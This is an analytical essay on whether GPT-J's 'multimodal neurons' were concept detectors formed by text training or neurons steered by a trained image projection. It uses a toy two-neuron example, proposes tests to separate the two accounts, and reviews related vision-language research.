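Schwettmann and colleagues write that multimodal neurons "emerge" even when the image encoder and the language model learn separately. The word is ambiguous, because Merullo and colleagues did not change any neuron in GPT-J when they trained the projection. L14.u2019, the horse neuron, had the same weights before and after. Before the training, though, GPT-J had no way to take in pictures, so nobody would have called the neuron multimodal. Whether it already existed depends on whether one means its weights, its role in text or its response to pictures.

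Every neuron's input weights $k_n$ and output weights $v_n$ come from GPT-J's training on text. As soon as GPT-J was released, anyone could have decoded the words that L14.u2019 promotes. The projection can't change which words a neuron promotes. It affects only which neurons a picture activates, and how strongly.

Training on text would probably not have given the neuron these output weights unless they helped GPT-J predict horse-related words in some text. But Schwettmann and colleagues' tests don't establish what kind of text activates it.

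The neurons acquire their response to pictures when the projection is trained. Before that, the projection is a random matrix. Even a random matrix keeps similar patches fairly similar, so a few of GPT-J's neurons might respond mainly to horses by chance, but there is no reason those neurons should also be the ones that promote "horses" and "ponies". Training the projection makes the same neurons do both, but how it does so is an open question.

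### Ready-made detectors or steering?

One account, the detector account, is that training on text had already produced neurons that detect concepts. Text can refer to horses in many ways, and a neuron that responds to all of them is more useful for prediction than one that responds to a single phrase. The projection would then only have to map BEIT's representations of horse patches to whatever direction these neurons already detect.

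The projection was trained only to make the captions more likely. That objective doesn't require the neurons involved to represent horses when GPT-J processes text. On the steering account, the projection could have learned to activate any neurons that raise the probability of "horse", whatever they normally do.

Both accounts have some support. Krojer and colleagues found that projected image vectors in other frozen models resemble the vectors of fitting words in context, as the detector account predicts, but much of that resemblance came from training on captions. In GPT-J, the unreadable neurons that score highly for several different photos are easier to explain as useful levers than as detectors of anything in the picture. Both accounts could be right, for different neurons.

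### How training could pick the wrong neuron

A small example shows that steering is possible. Suppose the language model's input vector $x$ has two dimensions and the model has two neurons, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In text, the first neuron, the horse neuron, responds to passages about horses, and each unit of its activation adds 1 to the logit for "horse". The second, the Trojan neuron, responds to the word "Trojan", and each unit of its activation adds 2 to the same logit, because "horse" often comes next.

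Let the horse neuron read the first dimension of $x$ and the Trojan neuron the second. While both are active, the logit is

$$y = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

The image encoder describes a horse patch with a vector $f$ of length 1, and the projection gives $x = Pf$. The gradient of the logit with respect to the projection is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial P} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} f^{\top},$$

so a training step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$. Suppose the untrained projection happens to activate both neurons weakly.

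| Training steps | Horse neuron | Trojan neuron | Logit for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 |

After ten steps the Trojan neuron is nearly twice as active as the horse neuron, and its attribution score is 4.2 against 1.1. It is active at horse patches, it promotes "horse", and switching it off would remove most of the effect. It would pass for a multimodal horse neuron, although in text it has nothing to do with the animal. (Real training raises the log-probability instead of the logit. That shortens the steps as "horse" becomes likely but leaves their direction unchanged, as long as the neurons affect no other word.)

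In a real model, however, they would affect other words. If a third neuron also responds to "Trojan" and adds 1.8 to the logit for "virus", moving $x$ along the second dimension raises the logit for "horse" by 2 and the logit for "virus" by 1.8, a net gain of 0.2. Moving it along the first dimension still gives a net gain of 1. If only those two words compete, training now favours the horse neuron five to one.

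Perhaps the best argument for the detector account is that the projection can't activate one neuron in isolation, because GPT-J's hundreds of thousands of neurons all read from the same stream. A direction that means "horse" in text should activate a set of neurons whose effects fit together, such as promoting "ridden" and "saddle" later in the caption. A direction that merely happens to raise the probability of "horse" will usually have side effects that make the rest of the caption worse. But training only has to find a direction with tolerable side effects, and text may never produce that direction.

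### What a single matrix rules out

The projection must also be the same for every photo. Conceptual Captions has about three million photos with 196 patches each, or nearly 600 million patch vectors. Once a linear map's outputs for 1,024 independent vectors in a 1,024-dimensional space are set, its output for every other patch follows. For example, if BEIT's vector for a pony lies halfway between its vectors for a horse and a dog, the pony's projected vector must lie halfway between theirs.

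So the projection can't have memorised which neurons to activate for which photo. If a neuron responds to horses in photos outside the training set, BEIT must already represent horses consistently and differently from most other things. The image encoder provides that part of the ability under either account.

There is a similar limit on the language model's side. If we ignore normalisation, a patch's direct input to a neuron in the first layer is

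$$k_n \cdot (Pf) = (P^{\top} k_n) \cdot f.$$

Training the projection therefore gives each neuron a filter over BEIT's features, $P^{\top} k_n$. But the layer has 16,384 neurons whose input weights lie in only 4,096 dimensions. Once the filters for 4,096 independent neurons are set, training can't separately choose filters for the other 12,288, let alone for neurons in later layers.

These limits rule out arbitrary pairings of photos and neurons, but they don't rule out steering, because the Trojan neuron in the example would respond to every horse patch through one shared matrix. The limits only make it more likely that a successful projection uses structure that both networks already have.

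### Tests that would separate the two accounts

| Test | Result that favours ready-made detectors | Result that favours steering |
|---|---|---|
| Train several projections from different random starts | The same neurons respond to horses each time | Different neurons do |
| Swap nouns throughout the captions, for example "horse" and "pizza" | The swapped captions are much harder to learn | They are about as easy to learn |
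| Replace the language model with an untrained one | The model can use images far less well | It can use them nearly as well |
| Fit the projection without the language model's gradients | The horse neuron still responds to horses | It no longer does |
| Record the neuron on text before attaching any projection | It responds to passages about horses | It responds to something else |

Schwettmann and colleagues report none of these tests, and the random networks that Merullo and colleagues tried were image encoders, not language models.

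Training the projection from several random starts may not settle the question. In the two-neuron example, any start that activates both neurons eventually puts the Trojan neuron ahead, so repeated runs could agree on the wrong neuron. If a start leaves the Trojan neuron inactive, that neuron gets no gradient, and training uses only the horse neuron. Disagreement between runs would show that at least some neurons got their visual role by chance, but agreement would not rule out steering.

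Shuffling captions at random would mainly provide a baseline. The projection could learn how captions usually sound but not what is in the photo, so any neuron that still scored highly would have a general role in captioning. Swapping nouns consistently is more informative because the pairing between pictures and words remains learnable. BEIT represents horses as similar to cows, and presumably GPT-J does too, but if the captions call horses "pizza", similar pictures no longer go with similar words. A projection that relies on matching structure should struggle with this more than one that can steer any neuron.

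To fit a projection without gradients from GPT-J, one could use ordinary regression. Let $f_i$ be BEIT's average vector for photo $i$ and $t_i$ GPT-J's vector for the main noun in its caption, taken from some layer where the vector reflects the surrounding text. The projection is then

$$P = \arg\min_{P} \sum_i \lVert P f_i - t_i \rVert^2.$$

This regression uses captions but never measures how the projected vectors change GPT-J's output, so it can't learn which vectors activate useful neurons. If L14.u2019 responded to horses under this projection, the response could be explained without assuming that training had steered the vectors toward that neuron. The absence of a response would be weaker evidence, because the regression might just have mapped the images poorly.

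The most direct test is to collect the passages that activate L14.u2019 most, which requires no pictures. Responses to passages about stables, jockeys and foals would support the detector account for this neuron, while a response to only a single phrase would count against it.

### An untrained language model as a control

An untrained GPT-J could hardly write captions even with a perfect projection, because it hasn't learned English. Image classification is a fairer way to compare pretrained and untrained models, since a small trained output layer can replace the vocabulary. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They froze its attention and MLP blocks and fed it patches of raw pixels, without an image encoder. They trained a linear input layer, a linear output layer, the position vectors and the normalisation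 parameters, which together make up less than 0.1% of the weights.

The text-trained GPT-2 did better than the same network with random weights on every image test. But Lu and colleagues used one learning rate for nearly all their experiments and apparently ran each only once. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated several of the tests with three runs each, choosing the best learning rate for each kind of model.

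| Images | Lu and colleagues, text-trained | Lu and colleagues, random weights | Rothermel and colleagues, text-trained | Rothermel and colleagues, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 91.7% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 68.2% | 61.7% | 66.3% | 61.8% |
| The same photos, one pixel at a time | 38.6% | 36.1% | 54.7% | 44.2% |

Lu and colleagues had also reported that the frozen model performed about as well as a fully trained one. That finding didn't hold in the retest, where a fully trained network reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10. Text training still beat random weights, although its advantage on handwritten digits shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5.

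In the version most like LiMBeR, Lu and colleagues trained only the input and output layers. The model scored 61.5% on CIFAR-10 with GPT-2's learned weights and 55.0% with random ones. When they trained only the output layer and left the input layer random, the text-trained model scored 25%. The frozen network was therefore of little use for images until an input layer was trained to fit it, as expected if the visual role comes from the projection.

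Lu and colleagues tested whether text training helped merely by giving the weights better sizes. They built networks with random weights that matched the mean and spread of GPT-2's weights in each layer. These networks scored 97.2% on handwritten digits, recovering most of the advantage. On CIFAR-10 they scored 56.5%, worse than ordinary random weights, so the benefit there must come from something more specific that GPT-2 had learned.

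The benefit of text training need not come from concepts. The text-trained network also did better on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of digits, where Rothermel and colleagues measured 46.1% against 38.9%. Lu and colleagues attribute the benefit mostly to attention, which they think learns general ways of combining information across a sequence. Because the output layer was new, it made no difference whether any neuron promoted the word "horse". These experiments suggest that text training prepares a whole network to process images somewhat better, but they provide little evidence about the neurons in question. A random network also got more than nine tenths of the text-trained one's score on CIFAR-10, so steering could still play a large part.

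### A block of LLaMA inside an image classifier

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023), Pang, Xie and colleagues used a task that involves no language. They took the last block of LLaMA-7B, a text model from Meta, and inserted it near the end of an image classifier. They kept the block frozen, put a trainable linear map on either side of it and trained everything else from scratch.

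The block raised a small classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.1% to 80.7%. Part of this gain came from the extra trainable weights, because a version with the same two linear maps but a simple non-linear step in place of the LLaMA block reached 80.4%. The remaining 0.3 points correspond to about 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The block also improved nearly all results on tests with video, 3D shapes and questions about pictures, though mostly by small amounts.

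A block with random weights lowered the accuracy to 76.9%, but Pang and colleagues trained that block along with the classifier instead of freezing it. When they trained the LLaMA block in the same way, accuracy also fell, to 78.9%, which they attributed to overfitting. The low score for the random block may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of training such a large block on ImageNet, and not only the lack of text training. A frozen random block would have been the right comparison.

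In shorter training runs, the block's position also mattered. The plain classifier scored 75.3%, and adding the LLaMA block raised accuracy to 75.8% at the end of the network but lowered it to 72.7% at the start. This suggests that a text model's layers are more useful for features that already describe objects than for raw visual detail. BEIT gives GPT-J processed features of this sort, so LiMBeR is closer to the case where the block came at the end.

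However, the classifier's layers were trained with gradients passed through the frozen block, so they could adapt to whatever it did and steer it with far more trainable weights than LiMBeR's projection has. Pang and colleagues also removed the block's position information and let every patch attend to every other, and both changes differ from how LLaMA processes text. They propose that the block amplifies informative patches, and they show that activity in the combined network follows the outlines of objects more closely. They didn't examine individual neurons or the words those neurons promote.

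### Does more text make a model better at seeing?

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion weights, on between zero and 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to an image encoder and tested it on 16 sets of questions about pictures. Scores generally rose with the amount of text and the size of the model.

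Han and colleagues provide another control with untrained language models, but they didn't keep the language models frozen. After training a small network as the projection, they tuned the language model on 3.5 million examples, about two million of which included images. The results show that training on text makes a model easier to adapt to images, but not that its neurons were ready to respond to images before that tuning.

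The kind of text also mattered. Across 105 models with three billion weights, scores on general questions about pictures correlated with scores on reading text in images (0.37). Scores on questions that needed knowledge formed a second group with scores on counting and spatial puzzles (0.33). There was almost no correlation between the two groups. Han and colleagues infer that text gives a model two largely separate abilities, one for perception and one for reasoning, though the correlations within each group are modest for such a firm division.

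Reasoning improved steadily with three different image encoders as the share of code, mathematics and science in the training text grew to 75%. Perception followed no common pattern across the encoders, and it fell most when perception examples were removed from the later training on images. The evidence that visual ability comes from text is therefore weakest for perception, which matters most here because it includes recognising and naming a horse.

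Text seems to contribute something to perception. Of 16 models that each learned from a single source, the one trained on general web pages was best at telling whether an object was in a picture, especially a small one. Han and colleagues suggest that varied text mentions many minor objects and so forces a model to represent them, which would fit the detector account. In another experiment, 60% of the training text involved reasoning, and raising the share that described visible things from 5% to 15% lifted the average score from 31.9 to 32.7. At 30%, the score fell to 31.6. Since the team used one random seed throughout, differences of under a point could be noise.

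Some of the gains may not come from visual ability. Han and colleagues first trained their two largest-scale models on the questions and answers without the pictures, then trained them as normal. The extra step raised average scores by about 0.9 points because the models had become better at handling the question format and at guessing from prior knowledge. A language model trained on more text would have a similar advantage.

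In the GPT-J study, Schwettmann and colleagues tested only pictures, so they did not show that neurons respond to the same concept in text and in pictures. Han and colleagues cite the study as having found such neurons. The detector account would be well supported if it had.

Later work supports the general point that a language model needs no tuning to handle new kinds of input. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) connected encoders for 3D shapes to several language models and got strong results by training only the projector. Both accounts predict this, so the result doesn't favor either one.

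### Do images and text have the same structure?

The detector account would be more plausible if networks trained on pictures and on text represented the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that they increasingly do. As vision and language models grow, their representations become more alike in which things they treat as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues suggest this happens because both are approaching the same statistical description of reality. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects human judgments.

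In their comparison of animals, Merullo and colleagues found little sign that GPT-J and its image encoders arrange concepts in the same way. If the two arrangements matched completely, a linear map could line up their vectors, and concepts would enter GPT-J already arranged to suit its neurons.

Similarity scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to what models learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another, using a measure that equals 1 when two models match completely in which inputs they represent as similar. Trained models scored 0.612, while models with random weights scored 0.864. Transformers evidently resemble each other before training, and training can make them less alike.

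Han and colleagues partly answer this objection. To measure agreement, they found each picture's 20 nearest neighbours according to a vision model and its caption's 20 nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted the overlap. Agreement generally increased as the share of reasoning text in the language model's training data rose to 75%, then declined. The language models compared had the same architecture and differed only in their training text, so architecture can't explain the change. Still, this measures agreement between whole sets of vectors, and two models could agree closely without either having a neuron that detects horses.

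*Better Together* (2025) trained a network on unpaired images and text and compared how each neuron responded to the two. For most of the neurons shown, the responses were strongly correlated, well above the highest correlation in an untrained network. So neurons can learn to respond similarly to images and text without captioned images. But this network's weights could change as it learned from both, whereas GPT-J was trained only on text and its weights stayed fixed while the projection was trained.

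*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compares a language model with a version adapted to images, using learned features instead of neurons. Features fitted to the text tokens stayed close to those of the original model, while features fitted to the image tokens diverged from the original ones in early layers. The paper attributes this divergence to the projector's output, which differs from the vectors the language model normally has in those layers. The same behavior in GPT-J would be a problem for the detector account, since most of GPT-J's high-scoring neurons are in layers 5 to 10. The account could still hold if projected images resemble text from later layers, as Krojer and colleagues found in other models.

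### A map that no caption trained

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) comes closest to fitting a projection without captions. For every word, the method finds the vector that, when added at a chosen layer, most increases a model's tendency to produce that word at that position or later. An image classifier has a corresponding vector for each class. A single rotation, fitted on a subset of words, roughly aligned the vectors of different models.

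They then took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to some of the image patches inside a vision-language model. The vision-language model changed its answer about which object was in the picture, but only for the region where they had added the vector. Because a rotation preserves all lengths and angles, it can't adjust each word's vector separately to produce this result, and can succeed only if the two models already arrange their words in much the same way.

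This is good evidence that text training produces a structure that also works for image patches, but it doesn't refute the steering account, because these vectors are steering directions. They describe what makes a model produce a word, not what its neurons detect when it reads one. Training LiMBeR's projection on captions moved the image vectors in much the same kind of direction. If vision models and language models arrange those directions alike, training the projection to steer the model could give nearly the same result as training it to match concepts.

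The experiment also moved vectors from a text model into a model already trained on images, whereas LiMBeR maps from an image encoder into a model trained only on text. BEIT never learned class vectors, but the method could still be used to test L14.u2019 with an image classifier that did. If text training had made the neuron a horse detector, then the classifier's vector for "horse", rotated into GPT-J by a map fitted only on other words, should activate it, and the map could not have learned to do this from captions.
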